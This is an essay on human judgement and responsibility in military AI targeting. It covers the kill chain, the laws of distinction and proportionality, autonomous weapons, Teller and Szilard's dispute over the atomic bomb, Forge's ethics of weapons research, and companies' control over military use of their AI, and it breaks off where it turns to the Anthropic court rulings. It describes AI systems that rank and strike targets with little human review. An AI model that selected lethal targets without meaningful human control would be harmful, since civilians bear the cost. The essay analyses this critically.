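# Human judgement and responsibility in the use of lethal force by military AI

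## Targeting, the law of war and the kinds of responsibility

Armed forces use artificial intelligence at most stages of choosing what to attack. Software searches surveillance footage, proposes people and objects as targets and helps estimate how many bystanders a bomb might kill. Some weapons can pick and strike a target after launch with no further human action. The debate over these systems centres on whether developers are accountable for how armies use them and whether users still control whom they attack.

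Suppose an engineer at a software company wrote the code that put a truck at the top of a list of targets, and the strike on the truck killed people who had no part in the war. Is the engineer, who never saw the list, responsible for the deaths? The question predates software. In 1945 the physicist Edward Teller held that making the atomic bomb gave scientists no special voice in its use. And did the officer who received the list decide anything, if the truck appeared on a screen with a score and a button to approve the attack, and the next entry came up a few seconds later?

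### From finding a target to striking it

American planners sort targets by how much time there is to plan the strike. For a deliberate target, such as a bridge, detailed planning starts about three days ahead, and the strike goes into a daily order for all aircraft. A dynamic target turns up too late for that, and staff may have to complete the whole targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, in minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the cycle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

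In a hypothetical case, an army is hunting for trucks that launch missiles, and one night a drone films a long truck backing into a shed at the edge of a village. Commanders have already decided what the sensors should look for and where. An analyst used to have to spot the truck in the footage, but software can now flag it. The Modern War Institute names two programmes meant to speed up this sequence, Israel's Gospel system and the American Project Maven, which led to the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform. The find step ends in a target nomination, which is only a proposal that someone look more closely at the truck and perhaps attack it.

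To fix the target, staff in the air operations centre turn other sensors on the shed and establish what the truck is and exactly where it stands. They can often divert a drone for this on their own authority, but sometimes the air commander has to choose between this and another use of the drone. Software can help by comparing data from several sensors. The Pentagon foresees this use in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. At dawn the truck drives off and the track step begins, in which operators must keep the truck in view. If they lose it behind a hill, they have to identify it again, since the next long truck on the road may be a different one. Some drones can now recognise and follow a vehicle by themselves; Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions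 Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, as an example.

Most of the legal work happens in the step that the Air Force calls "target", which can also take the longest. Staff check the truck against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and the list of places nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, and ask for approval from whoever holds the authority to attack. That may be the air commander, or the head of the operations centre if the commander has delegated the power. Certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the commander of the whole joint force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how Target Workbench, a Palantir application, can scan scattered data for signs of civilians near a target.

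Next, someone confirms again that the truck is hostile, and the order to engage goes to an aircraft's crew, who must receive and understand it before they fire. With an autonomous weapon, no crew carries out this last step. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second one. Just Security reports that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on parts of the cycle before and after firing.

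The Air Force acknowledges that attacking a dynamic target raises the risk to bystanders, because staff have less time to think about fuse settings or the direction of attack and may have to use whatever munition is already in the air. Commanders are supposed to weigh this risk against the risk of letting the target go.

### Three rules and who must keep them

The law of war governs every step of the targeting cycle. *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), a summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists three basic rules for conducting attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. States wrote them into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and the ICRC holds that they are also binding as customary law.

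Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a military advantage. Diakonia's *Principle of distinction* gives barracks as a clear case. The missile truck qualifies by its nature. The shed qualifies only through its use, and may stop qualifying once the truck has left. A truck of the same length that carries a drilling rig for wells does not qualify, even if it looks like the missile truck from above.

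Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close by. Say the shed shares a wall with a clinic where forty patients are asleep. The rule forbids the attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the launcher is about to fire on a city, the advantage is large. If it has a broken axle and no missiles, destroying it gains little, and the harm to the patients would clearly be excessive. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage. Software may estimate the number of deaths, but whether that number is excessive remains a judgement, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

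The rule of precautions requires the attacker to consider alternatives. If the truck will be on an empty road in an hour, and waiting is feasible, the army should wait. Defenders have duties too. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* covers both the attacker's obligations under Article 57 of the Protocol and the defender's under Article 58. A defender should not park launchers next to clinics, but if it does, the attacker's own duties remain. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law states that the commander must take precautions in all cases, and that an attack on a genuine military target may be a war crime if it is disproportionate or indiscriminate.

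These duties fall on people and on the parties they fight for. The Protocol addresses the parties to the conflict and, for precautions, those who plan or decide upon an attack. A program cannot be a party to a war, stand trial or pay compensation. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* quotes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Government experts who meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons also place responsibility on people and states. Their 2022 report, summarised in Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, holds a state answerable for wrongful acts that involve these weapons. Their draft text of early 2026 added that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred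 to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this addition in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), but argued that the principle means little unless people have real control over the weapon. Without that control, an officer can still have a legal duty that the software has made them unable to perform.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

People often confuse two kinds of system in this debate. A decision-support system, such as the software that put the truck on the officer's screen, finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observed that lawyers had written a great deal about autonomous weapons but comparatively little about decision support, although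 armies were building it into their targeting.

A weapon's autonomy does not depend on whether it is new or uses AI. Many navies have long mounted the Phalanx gun on their ships to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft, and *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* cites the US Navy's description of it as able to search, track, fire and check for a kill by itself. The Israeli Harpy drone has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. But a drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control is not autonomous. The important feature of an autonomous weapon, as Anews explains, is that the person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where.

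The boundary is still hard to draw in places. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only single targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks read a similar understanding into the record in September 2026, under which a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. "The three trucks that left this shed" would count as a specific group, but "any missile truck in this valley" would not, because the weapon itself would then identify which objects belong to the class. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones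 then search the area for each tank, it is doubtful that those targets still count as selected by a person.

The chair also said that the Geneva description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. American practice gives more weight to how forces choose to operate the system. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Used this way, Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon in American terms, though it may well count as autonomous on the chair's reading.

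Two common phrases describe how forces operate a weapon. With a person "in the loop", someone must approve each attack. With a person "on the loop", someone watches and can stop an attack that the machine has begun. If that person is distracted, asleep or has lost the radio link, the attack goes ahead under the second arrangement but not the first.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised doctrine, which it has not published, says the Pentagon expects to move from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, towards systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply is consistent with the expected change only if it describes current practice and not the future systems.

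How far the three rules restrict autonomous weapons is a matter of dispute. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025)

 makes the case that distinction limits when, where and how armies may use these weapons but cannot support a blanket ban. The Red Cross stresses that their effects are hard to predict and to limit, which makes the rules hard to keep. Both can be right. A gun that shoots at missiles over open sea raises few problems of distinction, and a drone that looks for fighters in a town raises a great many.

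### Approval without a decision

A person in the loop can approve every attack without really deciding anything. The most obvious cause is lack of time. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Royal United Services Institute, 2026) reports that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A single desk staffed around the clock would have about 29 seconds for each target, and ten desks would have just under five minutes. Not every identified target leads to an attack, and the general may have a larger staff in mind, but a person still needs time to consider whether a clinic is nearby, whether the target is on the no-strike list, and whether waiting an hour would allow an attack on an empty road.

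An officer who sees only a cropped image, the label "launcher" and a score of 0.94 has to either agree with the software or guess, and more time would not help. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when the screen shows evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. A useful test is whether the officer would have answered differently if the truck had been a drilling rig. If the officer would have given the same answer, the software chose the target.

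People also exercise judgement when they set the limits within which a weapon may fire. A captain who switches on the Phalanx far from any shipping lane approves no individual shot, but has decided where the gun may fire and at what kind of target. Counting approvals can therefore overstate or understate human control. This is one reason many states and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand, influence and answer for each use of force.

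### Five senses of "responsible"

Much of the argument over blame goes wrong because the word "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four, which *Hart on Responsibility* sets out, and illustrated them with the story of a drunken sea captain. One of the four is capacity, the mental abilities a person needs before anyone can hold them responsible. The other three, with two refinements, give the five senses that matter here.

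Being responsible for something can mean having caused it. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a storm is responsible for a flood, though nobody blames the storm. Responsibility can also mean deserving blame, which requires some fault, such as malice or carelessness, or being legally liable, so that a court may punish someone or order them to pay. Legal liability and blame often don't coincide, since a state can owe compensation for what its soldiers did even if nobody meant harm.

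Responsibility can also be a duty that someone holds in advance. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that such duties often concern results as well as efforts. A ship's captain, for example, has to get the passengers safely to port, not just try to.

The last sense of responsibility is owing an explanation. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, considers this the basic sense. For him, a responsible person can answer the question "Why did you do that?" with reasons. The reasons may justify the act or only excuse it, and they need not be good ones. Gardner thought that Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg had tied responsibility too closely to blame and punishment. Not every explanation of an event counts as an answer in this sense. If the wind blows someone sideways into a stranger, the wind explains the collision, but the person has not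 given a reason for it. Similarly, a log that shows which pixels raised a truck's score explains the score, but it does not mean that anyone has answered for the strike.

In the truck example, the operators lost the truck behind the hill and picked up another, and the missile killed four workers with a drilling rig. The pilot who fired caused the deaths but deserves no blame, because the order was valid and the pilot had no reason to doubt it. The officer who approved the strike deserves blame for not opening a second image that showed the drill. The officer may still escape conviction, because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, and the officer mistook the rig for a launcher. The state may still owe compensation. The commander was off duty and took no part in the strike, but had a standing duty to see that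 staff checked a target again after losing sight of it. If the commander had set up sound checks and trained staff to use them, the duty went unfulfilled but the commander was not at fault.

The engineer's code scored the rig highly because the training images contained hardly any drilling rigs, so the engineer helped to cause the deaths. Blame depends on further facts, such as whether the engineer knew the images were missing, warned anyone, or had any say over how the army would use the scores. Philosophers who write of a "responsibility gap" worry that in some cases those facts will leave no one who can fairly be blamed. Even then, people can ask the engineer why the system was deployed with those images missing from its training, and they can expect the engineer, unlike the software, to give reasons.

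## Deciding whether to build a weapon: Teller's argument and the replies to it

The engineer whose code ranked the drilling rig as a target had choices long before the strike, starting with whether to take the job. In the summer of 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, argued over what they owed the world for having worked on it. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered in May. The American bomb was nearly ready, and Japan was the remaining enemy.

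### The petition of July 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had done as much as anyone to start the work. In 1939 he and his colleague Eugene Wigner, both friends of Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the bomb. Teller drove Szilard to Einstein's house. In 1945 Szilard drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan and sent copies to other project sites.

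Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, compared the scientists with ordinary Germans. He wrote that many Americans thought individual Germans shared the guilt for their country's crimes because they had not protested. Those Germans might answer that protest would have achieved nothing, but Szilard found this hard to accept even from people who would have risked their lives by speaking. American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He added that the public did not know about the choice, which increased the responsibility of the few who did.

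The version sent with this letter asked President Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war. The final text of 17 July was milder. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers granted that the United States might in some circumstances be forced to use the bomb. They asked Truman not to use it unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. All 70 signers worked at the Chicago laboratory. Wigner signed, as did an assistant director, several research assistants and a staff sergeant.

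Truman never saw the petition. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed through several hands to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Someone later compiled two lists of the signers and marked each person "Important" or "Not Important", often adding the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which would mean that Szilard had underestimated the risk of signing.

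### Teller's refusal

Szilard wanted Teller to sign the petition and circulate it at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Teller (1945) replied in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that he had decided to do nothing.

Szilard's covering letter is dated 4 July, but Teller's reply may have been written two days earlier. Some printings date the reply 4 July as well, but Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, cites a copy dated 2 July in the papers of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Teller (1983), in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, maintained that he had replied several days after receiving Szilard's letter, and attributed the discrepancy to Szilard's odd habits. But Teller's letter opens by referring to "our discussion" and mentions neither the petition nor the silent Germans. He had recently talked with Szilard in Chicago and may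 have been answering that conversation, in which case he had not yet read the comparison.

What Teller called his main point takes up a few lines near the end of the letter. It amounts to this:

- It is an accident that these particular scientists made the bomb, and the accident gives them no title to decide how to use it.
- That decision belongs to the people as a whole.
- The people can decide only if they know the facts, so the scientist's one duty is to make the facts known, once the military situation allows it.

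Teller is more troubled in the rest of the letter, where he says he has no hope of clearing his conscience. He had joined because the problems interested him, and he said that a sense of duty could have kept him out of such work but not drawn him into it. If Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, he would quit, though he would hardly start protesting. But he doubted that anyone could outlaw a single weapon, and he thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

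Teller made much the same argument five years later about the hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would try to develop it. Soon afterwards, in an article called "Back to the Laboratories" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Teller urged physicists to return to weapons work. He wrote that the scientist's job is to find out how the laws of nature operate and how people can use them. He held that the American people and their elected representatives should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb and whether to use it.

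### Did Teller follow his own rule?

Teller had spent the previous autumn trying to bring about Truman's decision. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, he called on Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, on his own initiative, and he also visited Senator Brien McMahon, who already favoured the bomb. He described both visits in an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Edward Teller, 1986* (1986). Voters heard almost nothing of this. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the debate of those months as fierce but largely secret.

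Teller could have replied that lobbying a commissioner in private respected the authority of elected leaders, because the decision remained Truman's. The same reasoning would apply to Szilard's petition, whose signers also left the decision to Truman.

His accounts of why he did not sign also changed. In December 1970 he told a scientific meeting in Chicago that he had "fully and heartily agreed" with Szilard, and that Oppenheimer had talked him out of signing. Shapley reported in *The Scientist as Doctor Strangelove* that the audience was astonished. In his 1983 account, he had only been inclined to sign, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence politics, and he felt relieved that he did not have to act. Years later he learned that Oppenheimer had been giving political advice himself. On 16 June 1945 a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer,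 had recommended using the bomb without warning.

None of this agrees well with the letter, in which Teller wrote that Szilard's objections had not really convinced him. He may have played down his doubts there, which would partly explain the difference. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and Teller expected Oppenheimer to see the letter. He sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying that he believed it matched Oppenheimer's views on the main points. Wellerstein, following the historian Robert Crease, suspects that Teller later described the past as he wished it had been. The letter is still the better evidence of what Teller thought in 1945, since he wrote it before Hiroshima and had no reputation to repair.

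By 1983 Teller had revised his argument as well as his story. He still held that scientists' political opinions deserve no special weight, but he now thought that scientists must speak out when a political decision involves technical matters. He wrote that he had failed his first test by that standard. In his 2001 memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, he conceded that Szilard was right about the special responsibility of those who made the bomb, and he faulted the scientists for never working out how to demonstrate it over Tokyo. This later position is consistent with his lobbying but not with his refusal in 1945. It is also consistent with the 1950 article if that article was only about who makes the final decision.

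Teller's failure to follow the rule does not make the rule wrong, and people who build weapons still rely on parts of it.

### Deciding and contributing

"Accident" is a strange word for a project that Szilard had lobbied for and that Teller had joined out of curiosity. Teller probably meant that skill in physics does not qualify anyone to decide questions of war, and he was right about that. But a scientist can lack any right to decide how a weapon is used and still be responsible for helping to make it, just as a locksmith who has no say over who may enter a house is still responsible for knowingly cutting a key for a burglar. Szilard could fairly ask Teller why he was working on the bomb, and Teller evidently agreed, since he gave his reasons and asked whether his friends considered it a crime to continue.

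Szilard and his allies did not claim a right to decide. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report on the political consequences of the bomb. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said that they did not presume to speak with authority on national or international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

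They also wrote that scientists had once been able to disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that nuclear weapons had ended this because they were so much more dangerous. It is hard to see why the maker of a less dangerous weapon should bear no responsibility, although a greater danger does call for greater care. If only the makers of weapons as dangerous as nuclear ones were responsible, hardly anyone who writes targeting software would be responsible for how it is used.

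Teller's appeal to the people had little force in July 1945, because the people did not know that the bomb existed. He expected the government to lift the secrecy when the military situation permitted, which in practice meant after the first bomb had been dropped. The public could therefore have a say only over later bombs. The argument is stronger if an elected president decides on the people's behalf, but a president also needs to hear from those who understand the weapon, and Groves kept the petition from him.

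Szilard answered the problem of secrecy by describing the project's scientists as a sample of the population, and the only part of it able to form an opinion. But seventy people from one laboratory, in Chicago, were a poor sample. The scientists there had finished their main work months earlier and had time to reflect, while those at Los Alamos were still racing to finish the bomb. Secrecy was a reason for the scientists to speak, but they could not know what an informed public would have wanted.

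Public explanations of the hydrogen bomb also came too late for citizens to inform the president's decision to develop it. *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) explained the weapon on national radio on 26 February 1950, almost four weeks after Truman announced the decision. In a March talk excerpted in *The hell bomb*, the physicist Robert Bacher, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a Los Angeles audience that democracy depends on citizens who have the information to decide intelligently.

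The only duty Teller accepted without reservation was to make the facts known, and in 1983 he was still proposing that the government release nearly all classified material after a year. In 1945, however, the law forbade him to make the facts known, so a scientist who recognised only this duty would have had no duties until the bomb had been dropped. Teller did not quite believe that it was his only duty, because he had told Szilard that he would stop work if the objections persuaded him.

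Teller suggested that using the bomb in combat might teach the public about it, but he did not address the people it would kill. Franck and colleagues proposed setting the bomb off in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other nations. The government's panel of four scientists saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and Wellerstein points out that nobody on the project put technical effort into finding one. It is therefore unknown whether a demonstration would have moved Japan to surrender. Only the scientists could have worked out whether a demonstration was feasible, and they did not need any authority over the war to do so.

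### Objecting to the weapon itself

Szilard's petition concerned the use of a bomb that was almost finished. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even. No member endorsed the effort, and six wrote that the country should never produce the bomb. It could devastate hundreds of square miles, so no one could confine its effects to a military target.

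In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and that the American stock of atomic bombs was large enough for retaliation.

Their objection is serious for Teller, who wanted to separate making a weapon from choosing how to use it. The separation is reasonable when a weapon has both acceptable and unacceptable uses, because the user's choice then makes the moral difference. If every likely use is a massacre, the user has no good option, and the maker knows this in advance. The obvious answer to the objection is that a hydrogen bomb can deter an enemy without being detonated. The six members replied that atomic bombs would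 deter just as well.

Teller thought this naive. In the 1986 interview he cited the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov as evidence that Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had begun some 18 months before the American debate. The dissenters did not fully agree among themselves. Galison and Bernstein report that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did, and that he had changed his mind about it more than once since 1944. Truman overruled the committee three months after its report.

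Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had gone further than any of them and left. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes a 1985 essay in which Rotblat recalled convincing himself that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. He had never meant the Allies to drop it, even on Germany. For a time he stayed on unhappily because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up long before. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he left before Christmas. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

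Rotblat joined the bomb project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left when that reason no longer applied. More than half a year later, the Chicago signers noted in their petition that the German danger had passed, but they protested while staying in their jobs. Teller had joined because the work interested him, and Germany's defeat did not change that.

### Forge's case against designing weapons

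Rotblat could stop working on the bomb, but he could not take back what he had already contributed. The philosopher John Forge drew from the bomb the general lesson that a weapon designed for one purpose may later serve another that its designers would have rejected. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) held that engineers are responsible for the uses of the tools they design, including weapons. He still allowed weapons research where there was a strong assurance that the results would be used only as a just means in a just cause. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he took a harder line, arguing against Jai Galliott, an ethicist who has worked for military forces, that a moral person does no weapons research at all.

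Forge starts from the principle that harming someone is wrong unless there is good reason to believe that doing so will prevent at least as much harm. He applies the same condition to providing the means to harm. Designers make weapons primarily to kill, and a weapon's power to deter depends on its power to kill. People can also copy a design for decades, in places its designer never considered, so no designer can have good reason to believe that all its uses will be justified. Forge says Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but the Soviet army later used tanks of the same design to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

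Forge argues that a designer is always responsible for having provided a means to kill, but is responsible for particular killings only if there was reason to expect the weapon's use in that conflict. On this view, Paul Mauser, who designed a carbine in 1898, is not responsible for the massacres that German killing squads committed with it in the Soviet Union. Elsewhere in the exchange Forge is less careful, and holds Mikhail Kalashnikov responsible for a use of his rifle in 1953 that Kalashnikov could not have known about when he began work in 1941. It would be better to say that Kalashnikov could foresee the kind of use. He could expect that some government would one day turn an army rifle on a crowd, even though he could not have predicted when or where.

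Galliott objects that cars kill people too, and nobody tells engineers to stop designing them. Forge replies that killing is not what a truck is for, even if a terrorist drives one into a crowd. His distinction can be applied to software. The purpose of a program written to rank targets is attack, even though a person fires the weapon. A general image classifier doesn't have that purpose until an army adapts it for targeting. If the maker helps with the adaptation, it can no longer use the classifier's original purpose as an excuse.

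The weakest step in Forge's argument is the demand that all uses be justified. His own principle only compares the harm prevented with the harm caused, and a designer might reasonably expect a weapon to prevent far more harm than its misuse will cause. Forge could answer that nobody can add up the effects of a design over a century, but the same is true of the effects of leaving a country without the weapon. He escapes this difficulty only because he holds that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, and anyone who thinks it can be will disagree with him there. The T-34 is also a difficult case for him. On his view the Soviet Union was right to build the tank but its designers were wrong to design it, even though the factories could not have built it without a design.

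Supporters of weapons research argue that weapons prevent harm. In an interview for Popular Science's *Bombs, Science, and Love*, Teller said that peace required putting weapons in the hands of those who wanted peace, and that America had won the Cold War without bloodshed because it had better weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but it is uncertain how much the weapons contributed to that, and "without bloodshed" leaves out Korea and Vietnam. Rotblat had also joined the Manhattan Project for deterrence. But the threat that leads people to build a weapon may pass within a few years, and the design will still exist.

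Self-defence gives an engineer whose country is being invaded a stronger reason to build a weapon. Forge is right that no weapon is inherently defensive, since even the Phalanx gun protects a ship that may be on its way to attack. But this engineer knows who the enemy is and how the army will probably use the weapon over the next year, and can see what happens if the army has no such weapon. The weapon could still be misused decades later, which is a reason to build in limits where possible. Galliott suggests a weapon that aborts a strike when it detects the Red Cross emblem.

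Galliott's other defence rests on democratic authority. He argues that states need people to be their tools, and that refusing may itself be wrong if the public has sanctioned a weapon and requires a designer's help. If the public has not endorsed the weapon, he blames the politicians. In 1945 Teller wrote that duty could not have drawn him into such work, but he later counted himself among the few scientists who thought it imperative to develop new weapons for the country's defence. Galliott's appeal to the public has the same problem of secrecy as Teller's, and voting for a defence budget hardly amounts to approving every weapon in it. Democracies also normally let people turn down a job. An engineer may reasonably defer to an elected government on a close question, but still has a reason for deferring and can be asked to give it. After the war, judges faced a harsher version of this issue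 at the trials of German industrialists.

### "If I refuse, someone else will build it"

Teller was already relying on this argument in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could not prevent it, only delay it by some years (quoted in Galison and Bernstein). Mather (1950), in *Prof. Kirtley F. mather, February 19, 1950*, saw nothing to gain if American scientists refused while Russian scientists carried on.

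The delay can be long for a whole country. Franck's committee guessed that once other nations had seen a bomb work, they would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The committee warned that America might need all of that time to spread its people and industry out of the big cities.

One person's refusal to work on a weapon usually delays it only briefly. According to Teller, more than ten thousand people eventually worked at Los Alamos. The laboratory ran for a little over two years before the first test, so if the absence of one average worker had slowed the project by a ten-thousandth, the test would have come about two hours later. The absence of a physicist who contributed as much as a hundred average workers would have delayed it by about eight days.

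Suppose an engineer is asked to write target-ranking software for a war that will last five more years, and the software will lead to 200 wrongful deaths a year, or 1,000 in all. If the engineer refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the company finds an equally good replacement at once, and a 10 per cent chance that the release is delayed by six months, which would spare 100 people. On average, refusing saves ten lives, or one per cent of the total.

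The result depends on who the replacement is. If the replacement is slightly less careful and the software causes 204 wrongful deaths a year, the expected total after a refusal is about 1,010, so refusing leads to ten more deaths on average. Galliott has this in mind when he warns of less reputable manufacturers taking up the work. Engineers have reason to be wary of this calculation, though, because few people think their successor would be better than they are.

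Engineers can also save more people by refusing together than by refusing separately. If only twenty engineers can write the software and all of them refuse, the project stops and 1,000 people live. That is 50 lives per engineer, although each would have saved only ten by refusing alone. Something similar may have begun in early 1950, when Mather said that the Atomic Energy Commission was finding it extremely difficult to recruit scientists for the hydrogen bomb.

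An engineer who accepts the work can deserve blame even if accepting makes only a small difference. Suppose ten soldiers shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent, and any one of the bullets would have killed him. Each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be to blame for the killing, which is absurd. A person can therefore deserve blame for taking part in a wrong that would have happened without them. The engineer's difference is also small only in comparison with the total, since ten deaths would be a catastrophe in any other line of work.

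The size of the difference does affect how much anyone can ask of the engineer. It is harder to demand that people give up their livelihood to save a hundredth of a life than to save ten lives. Szilard made a similar allowance for risk when he noted that the Germans would have endangered their lives by protesting, while the scientists would not.

Some people are also much harder to replace than others. Teller tried to share the credit for the hydrogen bomb, and Time's *The Work of Many Men* counted 58 names in his history of its development. The difficulty of blaming any one of so many contributors is known as the problem of many hands. Yet in 1986 he recalled that objections to the first design had forced him to find a more feasible one, and that he believed there would have been no second chance if the test had failed. Someone who believes that a weapon depended on him cannot also say that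 another person would have built it. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) even attributed the Soviet hydrogen bomb to Teller's campaign, though that is hard to reconcile with the date he gave for the start of Soviet work, unless Soviet spies had reported the earlier research at Los Alamos.

An engineer may justify accepting the work on the grounds that a replacement would be worse. Other people can check this by asking whether the engineer added the missing pictures of drilling rigs, tested the scores on them and objected when the army wanted to deploy the system too early. The justification fails if the engineer did only what any replacement would have done. Doing more requires some power over the product after delivery, which employees rarely have. Companies have tried to secure that power through contract terms, which led to the 2026 court rulings on the AI developer Anthropic.

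## Keeping a say over use: protests, contract terms and the Anthropic rulings

A company that wants to limit how an army uses its software can write the limits into the contract, or train the software to refuse certain tasks. After delivery it can hold back updates or cut off the service. Its employees can also refuse to do the work. The effect of these measures depends mostly on where the software runs. A company can switch off a service on its own servers, but it may have no access to a copy on a classified military network.

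### Google's staff and Microsoft's servers

In 2017 Google began building software for Project Maven to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

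Google left Maven after its staff refused together, but the project continued with other contractors, and Palantir built the platform that the military uses today. Staff refusal also cannot take back what a company has already delivered, because an army can keep running that version without the engineers who wrote it. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them on national security. Google had made the promise to the public, so no customer or employee had a contract that would have held the company to it.

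Microsoft had more direct control over its cloud services because they ran on its own servers. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and in September it disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. But it acted only after the press had alerted it, and Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere by then. Earlier that year Microsoft had acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines.

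### What a supplier controls on a classified network

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic, since 2024. The Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025 and receives it through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how little Anthropic could do about the model's use.

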